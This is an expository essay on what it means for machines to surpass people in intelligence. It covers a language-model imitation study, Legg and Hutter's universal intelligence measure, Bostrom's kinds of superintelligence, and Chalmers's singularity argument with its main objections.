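Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that a chain holds if, among other conditions, B sometimes uses its turn as judge to tell its partner to imitate C, and then continues as if it were C judging. Their bound on the tolerance for the whole chain is

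*ε* = *α*/*ζ* + *β* + *γ* + *δ*.

Here *α* is the tolerance within which A matches B, *β* is the tolerance within which B matches C, and *ζ* is the probability that B gives its partner this task. The error *γ* allows for B judging a little differently from C, and *δ* for the chance that A does worse when it imitates C directly than when it imitates B imitating C. If *ζ* is 0.1 and the other four quantities are 0.01, the bound is 0.13, so C would be right at most 63 percent of the time. If *ζ* falls to 0.01, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that current language models meet these conditions.

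They also ran 2,160 games among nine language models. With zero tolerance, the relation was transitive a little under 60 percent of the time. That figure rises with the tolerance, but at a tolerance of one half every model matches every other, so a perfect result there is uninformative.

Their counts for three of the models show how a chain can break. The last column weights the two kinds of partner equally, as the definition requires.

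| Imitator | Target and judge | Judge caught the imitator | Judge recognised its own copy | Judge right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | 36 of 38 games | 7 of 39 games | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 games | 39 of 40 games | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 of 40 games | 39 of 40 games | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 39 of 40 games | 7 of 39 games | 58% |

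With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent matches a judge who is right at most 60 percent of the time. Gemini then matches GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 matches Opus, but Gemini doesn't match Opus. This happens because GPT-5.4, as a judge, rejected nearly everyone, including 32 of 39 copies of itself. A judge who rejects everyone is right exactly half the time, so every agent matches it, even though it never mistakes an imitator for itself.

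The choice of tolerance also determines which model surpasses the other. With zero tolerance, GPT-5.4 surpasses Opus because it was right in 58 percent of games and Opus in 49 percent. With a tolerance of 0.1, each matches the other. Mitropolsky and colleagues warn that results for individual pairs are uncertain with samples of this size.

They still rank the models by averaging how often each one fools the others and how often it judges correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.769 and Ministral 8B last with 0.445, and the order broadly agrees with established benchmarks. But the score depends on which models are in the group, and no humans took part, so it can't show how far any model is above or below a person.

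Style also affected the results considerably. Judges asked about identity, manner or formatting in 88.5 percent of the games whose questions the researchers could classify, and relied only on substantive questions in 7.2 percent. When the researchers told judges to ignore such cues and test ability, Opus caught Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, in 7 of 25 games, down from 24 of 25. A failed imitation may therefore mean only that the target has a distinctive way of writing. Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that agreement with benchmarks doesn't prove their scores measure general intelligence.

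### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which requires no comparison with humans. To make this exact, they model an agent that takes actions and an environment that responds with an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins and a player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change her guess. Legg and Hutter think seemingly any game, problem or test can take this form.

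Legg and Hutter call the resulting measure universal intelligence:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*.
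- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

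Outperforming every human at one task adds very little to a score on this measure. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, played extremely well but could do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that a very simple learning program would score higher. The program would keep a table of which action had brought the most reward after each observation, choose that action 90 percent of the time and act at random otherwise. It would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment, even though it would be hopeless at chess.

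No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. To be sure that a description is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions, but it can't generally prove that any of them is the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable" and says that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest trying agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

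The weights are also open to dispute. They depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but even small differences matter. If a change of language adds ten bits to the program for one environment and none to the program for another, their relative weight changes by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that produces the weights.

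The measure has a maximum, and nobody knows how close people are to it. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so real machines can only approach its score. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but can't rule it out. If they are, no machine could surpass people by a wide margin on this measure, though he adds that a tiny lead might still decide a competition, as it does in a sprint.

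### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

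A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human's could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Chalmers nevertheless stipulates that greater speed alone is not greater intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, also ignores how long an agent takes to choose, and they object to including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. So a speed superintelligence can transform the world without being more intelligent than a person by either definition.

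In practice, speed is hard to separate from intelligence. Hutter points out that if an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. Many programs give better answers when they have more time, although others stop improving.

A faster agent also receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking. If a chemist's experiment takes a week, a mind running 1,000 times faster than hers has to wait what feels like 19 years for the result. Its advantage would be much greater in mathematics, where it could work without waiting for anything outside itself.

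The effect of adding more individuals is even less certain. Hutter observes that if their ability is fixed, none of them becomes more intelligent. A larger society may produce more inventions each year, and the group may be more intelligent than its members, as ant colonies seem to be. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

Comparing a group of machines only with individual people can also be misleading, because a thousand cooperating machines might outperform every individual person while doing no better than a well-run company of a thousand people. Bostrom's definition avoids this mistake by requiring the group to outperform any existing system, including companies and universities.

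Quality superintelligence is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by a machine far more intelligent than a human. Hutter notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. But Bostrom's definition gives no unit for measuring quality, so it doesn't specify how much smarter "vastly smarter" is.

### Wide on which scale?

Even if people agree on how to rank agents by intelligence, the size of the gaps between them depends on the scale. Chalmers raises this as a problem for his own argument for a singularity. If the argument works with one measure of intelligence, he says, it almost certainly fails with some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

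Take an invented scale on which a mouse scores 1, the most intelligent human 1,000 and a machine 10,000. The logarithm to base 10 puts them in the same order:

| Scale | Mouse | Most intelligent human | Machine | Human's lead over mouse | Machine's lead over human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 999 | 9,000 |
| Logarithm | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

On the original scale, the machine is nine times as far beyond the human as the human is beyond the mouse, so it easily counts as a superintelligence. On the logarithmic scale, the same machine's lead over the human is only a third of the human's lead over the mouse, so it doesn't count as one. The machine is more intelligent than the most intelligent human in both rows, so changing the scale affects whether it is a superintelligence but not whether it is above-human AI.

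To solve this, Chalmers counts steps in intelligence as ratios and defines superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This guarantees that enough equal steps will reach superintelligence, but the level of intelligence that the multiple represents still depends on the scale. On the original scale, 100 times the human's score is 100,000. On the logarithmic scale it is 300, which equals a 1 followed by 300 zeros on the original scale. Chalmers accepts that the measure has to fit people's intuitive judgements well enough that they would reasonably call the chosen multiple superintelligence.

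Rescaling can also make a small gap look enormous. Hutter imagines chess programs with intelligence *I* between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), programs at 0.99 and 0.999 score 100 and 1,000, and the score rises without limit as play approaches perfection. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible for chess, because an almost perfect program can't get much better. The same rescaling would work on universal intelligence, which also has a maximum.

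A margin means more when its unit is useful outside the measure, such as the hours an expert would need for a task or the share of open problems that a machine can solve. "It does in a day what takes a good engineer a year" is informative whatever intelligence turns out to be, but it describes only one kind of work. Chalmers also restates his argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming, so that it doesn't need a measure of intelligence as a whole. This version still relies on ratios, so it needs a sensible scale for each ability.

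### Three invented systems

Whether a machine surpasses the Turing test by a wide margin depends on the definition, as three imaginary machines show. The Conversationalist does as well as a human in the test and is average at everything else. The Crowd is average at everything, including conversation, but runs as 1,000 copies, each 100 times faster than a human. The Specialist is better than any human at mathematics and programming, but people recognise it as a machine as soon as it starts to chat.

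| Definition | Conversationalist | Crowd | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity in the Turing test | Yes | Yes, if a copy delays its replies | No |
| Human-level AI (Chalmers) | Yes | Yes | Depends on its other abilities |
| Above-human AI (Chalmers) | No | No, because speed doesn't count | Only if the measure gives its two subjects enough weight |
| Far better than everyone at everything (Good) | No | No | No |
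| Surpasses people in one-way imitation | Probably not, because people can imitate it too | Yes, if the judge can test for speed | No, because it can't pass as a person |
| Higher universal intelligence than an average person | No | Only if extra thinking leads to better choices | Unknown without its results elsewhere |
| Speed superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Yes | No |
| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Only if the copies work together very well | No |
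| Quality superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | No | At most within its two subjects |

The answers for the Crowd treat each copy as a separate machine, except in the row for collective superintelligence. Together, the copies do 100,000 years of human thinking in a year. That would be plenty for work that divides into small, ordinary pieces, such as checking every contract a government has signed, but it might not help much with a problem that no average person could solve in any amount of time. However, each copy could fit a century of study into a year, so the copies might not stay average for long.

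The Conversationalist does as well in the Turing test as any machine can, but it doesn't surpass people by any definition in the table. The Specialist fails the test, so it can't literally surpass it. Yet it is the only one of the three machines that starts out better than the best human programmers at writing software, including its successor's.

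## Whether machines above the human level are possible

The Specialist is imaginary, and a sceptic could answer that no machine will ever exceed human ability, at least not across as many subjects as a person can handle. Chalmers argues in two steps that such machines are possible. First, people can build a machine that matches an average human. Second, once they have a method for building that machine, they can improve the method until it produces a machine more intelligent than any human. Someone could accept only the first step, for example because she thinks engineers could copy a human mind but not improve on one.

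Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for the second, and he adds the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. The weaker premise, that strong AI is possible, sets no time limit, so showing that strong AI will take longer doesn't refute it.

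### Copying a brain

Chalmers bases his main argument for the first step on brain emulation. It has three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. He sees no reason to make an exception for the brain, since every other organ of the body appears to be a machine.

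He defines emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of an accountant would have to do accounts, hold a conversation and learn a new tax code about as well as she does, but it wouldn't have to give the exact answer she would have given on a particular day. If she is at least as intelligent as the average person, her emulation is human-level AI by definition. Nobody would have to understand how her intelligence works to build the emulation.

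The second premise rests partly on physics. Chalmers claims that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation would emulate any machine. This is a good reason to think emulation is possible in principle, but not that it will happen "before long", because nobody can expect to have enough computing power to simulate every particle in a brain. Emulation in practice would probably depend on a much coarser simulation, perhaps of neurons and their connections, behaving in the same way as the brain.

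In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for simulating a brain on a computer. This would need scans fine enough to show the brain's structure, a way to turn the scans into a working model, and computers powerful enough to run it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sandberg and Bostrom put the chance of success by 2064 at about 50 percent, but the date depends heavily on which features of neurons a simulation has to include.

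Chalmers is a little sceptical that brain emulation will happen within decades. His own "seat-of-the-pants" estimate is that good simulations of individual cells and their connections will exist by 2100. He then allows a century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and another for the body and its surroundings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Progress so far may therefore have been slow partly because so few people work on the problem.

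Some critics object that human intelligence depends on having a body or growing up in a culture, which a simulated brain would lack. Chalmers answers that engineers could simulate these too, or put the system in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. This would take more resources but wouldn't change the argument.

### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers also argues from evolution, which doesn't depend on copying a person. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too. Evolution had no foresight or intelligence, so designers who have both should be able to do it much faster.

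A critic can reply that evolution had help that people can't reproduce, such as divine intervention, or that it was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers responds by rewording the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without miracles. This makes it more plausible to infer that people can produce intelligence too, but anyone who believes in the miracle or the luck will now reject the first premise instead.

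Luck is the harder of these to rule out. Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, everyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Human evolution therefore seems to be no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this problem in their commentary on the argument.

Chalmers has some sympathy with a principle that would partly solve this by giving more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily. Octopuses may be better evidence that it does, because they became intelligent separately from humans, and humans would still exist if octopuses hadn't become intelligent. But octopuses are well below the human level, so they can show at most that the early stages of intelligence evolve easily.

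Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years. Engineers would only have to find some process that produces intelligence, not repeat that history, but nobody knows how much of the history was necessary. Because of these doubts, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relies mainly on emulation.

He also admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010, when he wrote his original article. He said then that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

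### The objection from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that the mind is not a machine, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved 30 years earlier. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving formulas from them. For any consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel constructed a formula that amounts to "This formula can't be proved in this system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false. A consistent system can't prove a falsehood of this kind, so the formula is unprovable and therefore true.

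Lucas applied this to minds in four steps.

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so anyone with enough time and paper could write out what it does as a proof in a formal system.
2. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula is true.
4. A person can therefore do something the machine can't, whichever machine it is.

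Adding the missing formula to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own Gödel formula. Lucas points out that giving the machine a rule that keeps adding such formulas forever doesn't help either, because the rule becomes part of the system, and the larger system has a further Gödel formula.

The argument seems to fail at the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the system's formula is true if the system is consistent. A suitable machine can prove this conditional as well as any person can. To know that the formula is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. If the system describes her own mind, she has to know that her reasoning contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if she is a machine, she can't prove hers.

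Lucas replies that people treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them, while a truly inconsistent machine would accept them and assert anything at all. He also thinks people have to assume they are consistent to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives the natural answer that people may have to assume this and still be wrong. Mathematicians made a similar mistake about the everyday idea of a set, which, as Lucas himself recalls, had seemed to be common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

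The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other objections. Paul Benacerraf suggested that the formal system for a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could construct its Gödel formula. People could then be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. People therefore seem to have the same kind of limitation as machines.

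Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would barely weaken the premise. Turing had remarked that a person who catches one machine in an error has not beaten all machines. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He granted that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all respects. Such a machine would not strictly meet Good's definition, since it would fail at one intellectual activity, asserting its own Gödel formula, but nobody has shown that designing a better machine requires this.

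Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact, built from valves and relays, might one day answer the Gödel question correctly and have a mind of its own, though he would then refuse to call it a machine. One can accept his use of the word and still believe that people could build something that outperforms them.

### Minds that are not ordinary computers

Penrose revived the Gödel argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. He concluded from it that consciousness arises from quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and that explaining consciousness might require a revolution in physics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI for a different reason, arguing that human thought, unlike the AI programs of his day, doesn't work by applying explicit rules to symbols.

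Chalmers answers both Penrose and Dreyfus by pointing out that an artificial system doesn't have to be a classical computer, or a computer of any kind. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that uses unusual quantum processes, and if a brain can use them, an engineer might build a device that does too. Dreyfus allows that the brain may work through large numbers of simple connected units instead of explicit rules. Artificial neural networks, including today's language models, are such systems. They run on ordinary computers, but nobody wrote rules of conversation for them to follow.

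This reply works better against Dreyfus than against Penrose, because engineers already have the alternative that Dreyfus left open. If Penrose were right, they would have to find an unknown physical process and then learn to build with it. Strong AI would still be possible, but progress in ordinary computing might not bring it any closer.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued that a machine limited to ordinary computation can't create one that exceeds those limits. He believes humans do exceed them, so he concluded that such a machine could never match humans or lead to superintelligence. Chalmers thinks this confuses intelligence with the kind of computation a system performs. If people are ordinary computers, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, so intelligence can vary enormously among systems that perform the same kind of computation. A machine might also use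 its ordinary outputs to control other physical processes and assemble a device that exceeds the limits of ordinary computation.

After these replies, Chalmers finds a form of dualism the most important objection. On this view, something nonphysical, such as consciousness, may affect what the brain does, and if nobody can build or simulate it, human-level AI may be impossible. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism but sees little evidence for this one, and he adds that it might be possible to imitate even a nonphysical cause of behaviour. He still doesn't regard the question as settled.

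### The Chinese room

Searle objects to the third premise of the emulation argument. The man in his Chinese room recognises the characters in each question only by their shapes, and copies out the characters that the rulebook specifies as the answer. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do and still doesn't understand Chinese.

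Some of Searle's critics replied that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle also considered a program that copies the brain of a Chinese speaker. In this version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He compared such a program to a simulated storm, which does not make anyone wet. He still thought an artefact could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

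If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, as Chalmers stipulates, Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't refute the premise that machines above the human level are possible, because Searle doesn't dispute the quality of the answers given by the man in the room. A simulated mathematician can produce a real proof, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar objection. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse well, but only by looking up replies. No one could build a store that large, so the example is more about what intelligence means than about what machines can do.

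Chalmers suggests that someone who equates intelligence with understanding can run his arguments in terms of understanding instead. The emulation argument wouldn't work against Searle in that form, because its third premise would then say that an emulation understands, which Searle denies. The evolutionary argument works better, since evolution produced beings that understand, and Searle allows that people might build an artefact that does too.

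Searle's objection therefore still matters to whether the machine has a mind. If he is right, an emulation of the accountant might do her job perfectly without experiencing or understanding anything, and a person who had her brain scanned in the hope of living on in a computer would be making a terrible mistake. Chalmers believes that a system would have a mind if it had the same internal computational structure as a brain, as well as the same outputs. Engineers can make progress without settling this question, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their review.

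### Improving the method

Chalmers bases the second step, from matching people to exceeding them, on the idea of an extendible method, a way of building AI that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. His argument has three premises.

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If so, people or machines will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield above-human AI.

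Chalmers says that the second and third premises follow immediately from the definition, so only the first needs support. But the third doesn't quite follow, because an improvement could take a machine from average to slightly above average and no further. To produce above-human AI, the method has to extend through the rest of the human range, and being "easily improved" doesn't guarantee that. A critic objected that no method can be extended without limit, and Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small, finite amount of extension. That is true if the human range is small compared with what the method can cover.

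Some ways of producing intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction, for example, produces human-level intelligence every day, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies, at least without something like genetic engineering.

Emulation has a similar problem. Once an emulation of the accountant behaves just like her, greater accuracy will only make it a better copy, not a great physicist. Chalmers's best argument that machines can match people relies on emulation, which may be no use for surpassing them.

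Chalmers fills the gap in two ways. First, emulation could lead to another method. Researchers could experiment on an emulated brain in ways they never could on a living one, modify it, or learn from it how thinking works. They could also run many emulated scientists on fast hardware and set them to work on the problem. Second, Chalmers thinks that if human-level AI is possible, it should also be possible through learning or artificial evolution, and both seem easy to extend. The first argument is stronger because it describes how emulation would help, while the second is largely a judgement about what is likely.

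In machine learning, engineers build an initial system and an algorithm that changes it in response to examples or results. They can then try a better algorithm, a bigger system or longer training. None of these changes depends on how capable the system already is, so there is no obvious reason for improvement to stop at the level of an average person. Chalmers expects the same of programs written by hand, since almost every program so far could have been improved, although he doubts that anyone will reach human-level AI that way.

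A system that learns by imitating people might run out of good examples as it nears the human level. Its builders would then need another way to correct it, such as experiments, proofs that a computer can check, or games with a definite winner.

### Kurzweil's list of advantages

Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that a machine with human-level abilities would soon surpass people because it would combine those abilities with the things computers already do better.

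- Machines can share what they learn. A surgeon can't copy her skill into a colleague's brain, so the colleague has to train for years too, but engineers can copy a trained program as quickly as they can copy a file.
- Computers can store huge numbers of facts exactly and retrieve them immediately.
- Electronic circuits work much faster than neurons.
- A machine can combine peak skills that no single human has time to develop, such as those of a great composer and a great chip designer.

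Not every kind of machine would automatically have all these advantages. Engineers could copy or speed up an emulation of the accountant, but it would forget names as she does, because its memories would depend on the same pattern of connections. A language model doesn't keep an exact record of the text it learned from either, although it can look things up in a database.

These advantages also don't all count as greater intelligence. Speed doesn't under Chalmers's stipulation, but combining skills does if intelligence is a total across subjects. In the earlier example of three people who each score 9 in a different subject and 6 in the other two, a machine with all three of their best scores would total 27 to their 21. But it would only tie with each of them in her best subject, which falls well short of Good's "far surpass". It might outperform them on problems that need two kinds of expertise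 at once, because the human experts would have to explain their subjects to each other.

Kurzweil's reasons therefore make a good case that a machine equal to a capable person in most respects would be more useful than that person. They are weaker evidence that it could solve problems that the best people in any field cannot.

### Could humans be at a limit?

Chalmers considers the objection that machines cannot surpass people because people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. He finds this implausible because humans appeared recently in evolutionary terms, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached the maximum. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who doubted Chalmers's overall argument, agreed that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence needed for civilisation were also the highest possible.

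Evolution also worked under restrictions that don't apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a brain has to run on the energy its owner can get from food. A computer can fill a building and have its own power station.

In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a discussion with Dennett, Chalmers defended the possibility of superintelligence by arguing that the minds of the hundred billion or so humans who have lived occupy only the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. The size of that space makes it easier to believe that it contains better minds, but doesn't prove that it does, because the rest could consist mostly of minds that are different from ours or less capable.

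IQ scores offer some evidence that human intelligence has not reached its limit. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that average scores have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculates that three centuries at this rate would add 90 points, enough for above-human intelligence by today's standard. But nobody knows whether scores could keep rising for that long, or how much of the rise reflects greater intelligence rather than greater familiarity with tests.

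A more modest version of the objection is that humans are at a local maximum, meaning that every small change to a human mind might make it worse, although much better minds are possible. Similarly, a walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the first small hill she reaches, even if there is a mountain nearby.

Chalmers replies that a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a local maximum has to be a peak in all of them at once. Designers can also go straight to a promising design some distance away, which he calls "hill-leaping". Aircraft engineers did this when they moved from propellers to jets, since no series of small improvements turns a piston engine into a jet engine. A machine that doesn't copy the brain also need not start on the same hill as humans.

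Alternatively, greater intelligence may be possible but beyond what humans can build. Evolution is a counterexample to the somewhat intuitive idea that nothing can make a thing cleverer than itself, since it produced people without any intelligence of its own. Chalmers grants that there may be limits to what people can build, but sees little reason to expect one to fall exactly at the human level. The objection also depends on the limit holding for every method of building machines.

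Even if the objection is right and no machine can be cleverer than the best humans in any single piece of reasoning, Chalmers thinks speed and numbers alone could produce something close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so doing even one scientist's share of the work in a second would take a speed-up of about 158 million times.

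### Evidence from games

Game-playing programs show that people can build machines that surpass their designers in at least some skills. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one, which none of its designers could have done.

Later versions of AlphaGo are a good example of an extendible method. The program that beat Lee had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat the earlier program 100 games to none. AlphaZero then used the same general approach to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and surpassed the best existing programs. Human skill at these games was evidently not close to the maximum, and this method was able to exceed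 it.

These programs took very different amounts of time to cross the human range. Chess programs were beating amateurs in the 1960s, about 30 years before Deep Blue's victory. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee five months later. Neither case shows how long it would take to cross the human range in general intelligence.

Games also make improvement unusually easy. The rules never change, a program can play millions of games without risk, and each game ends with a definite result. A system learning to run a hospital or develop a scientific theory would have far fewer chances to practise, and the people training it might disagree about whether it had done well. Mathematics and programming are closer to games, because a computer can often check a proof or test a program. A single language model can now be useful in a very wide range of subjects, but that does not make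 it better than every expert in them.

Even within a single game, a program that plays at a superhuman level can have a serious weakness. In 2023, the researcher Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's mistakes. He slowly built a large loop of stones around one of KataGo's groups while making moves elsewhere to draw its play away, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late, though most experienced human players would have noticed it.

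## How the singularity argument uses the premise

AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but it can't design Go programs, so people had to design its successor. A singularity requires a machine that can also design its own successor, and successors that are better still at designing. Chalmers explains where his argument needs such a machine and how far it must surpass people. The shortest version of the argument has two premises.

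1. There will be above-human AI.
2. If there is above-human AI, there will be superintelligence.

The first premise is that someone will build strong AI, and the second is that if someone does, a singularity will follow. Chalmers then splits the first premise into two steps and adds time limits and an exception to give the full argument.

1. *Equivalence:* there will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
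2. *Extension:* if there is human-level AI, there will be above-human AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. *Amplification:* if there is above-human AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, unless something prevents it. He supports equivalence, the claim that AI can match human intelligence, by appealing to brain emulation and evolution. He supports extension, the claim that AI can then exceed human intelligence, by arguing that AI can be created by a method that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. For amplification, the step from there to superintelligence, he turns Good's reasoning that smarter machines can design still smarter ones into a mathematical induction.

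### Where the margin over people comes in

| Step | Machine at the end of the step | Margin over people it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Human-level AI | None, if it equals an average person |
| Extension | Above-human AI | Any lead over the most intelligent person |
| Amplification | Superintelligence | At least a human's lead over a mouse |

A machine that only matches humans on the Turing test reaches, at most, the first step of the singularity argument. Matching them isn't enough to complete that step, because the test leaves most abilities untested.

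Extension is the first step that requires a machine to surpass people. The machine must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, even if only slightly, so it must be far more intelligent than an average person. A machine far more intelligent than every human appears only in the conclusion.

What "strong AI will lead to superintelligence" claims therefore depends on the meaning of "a wide margin". If the phrase means any lead over the most intelligent human, the claim is bold and needs an argument. If it means a lead like a human's over a mouse, strong AI already is superintelligence, so the claim is true by definition. The only open question is then whether machines would reach that level through an intelligence explosion or in some other way.

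*The Singularity May Never Be Near*, a sceptical paper from 2016, asks why the human level should be a tipping point, and whether that level is some sort of average. It adds that even superhuman AI might not be enough to start a singularity. In Chalmers's argument, the human level matters only because humans are the first designers, and the process starts when a machine surpasses its creator.

This raises a difficulty, because AI systems today are created by companies with thousands of researchers. A machine slightly more intelligent than the best of them might still be a worse designer than all of them together. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that running many machines could make up the difference (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a single leading developer could run the equivalent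 of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs like today's.

Their version has a weaker premise than Chalmers's, since expert-level AI need not surpass the most intelligent human. Its conclusion is also weaker, because they define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. That could happen without producing anything as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice.

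### Time limits and defeaters

The argument allows decades for amplification, as it does for extension ("soon after"), and "before too long" covers the total time for all three steps. The time allowed for each step starts only when the previous step is complete, so a delay in reaching human-level AI doesn't reduce the time allowed for the later steps.

Chalmers chose cautious time limits. Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021, in an article he later marked as obsolete, and Vinge had expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The failure of forecasts like these does not refute Chalmers's argument, but his limits are so long that nobody alive today is likely to see them expire.

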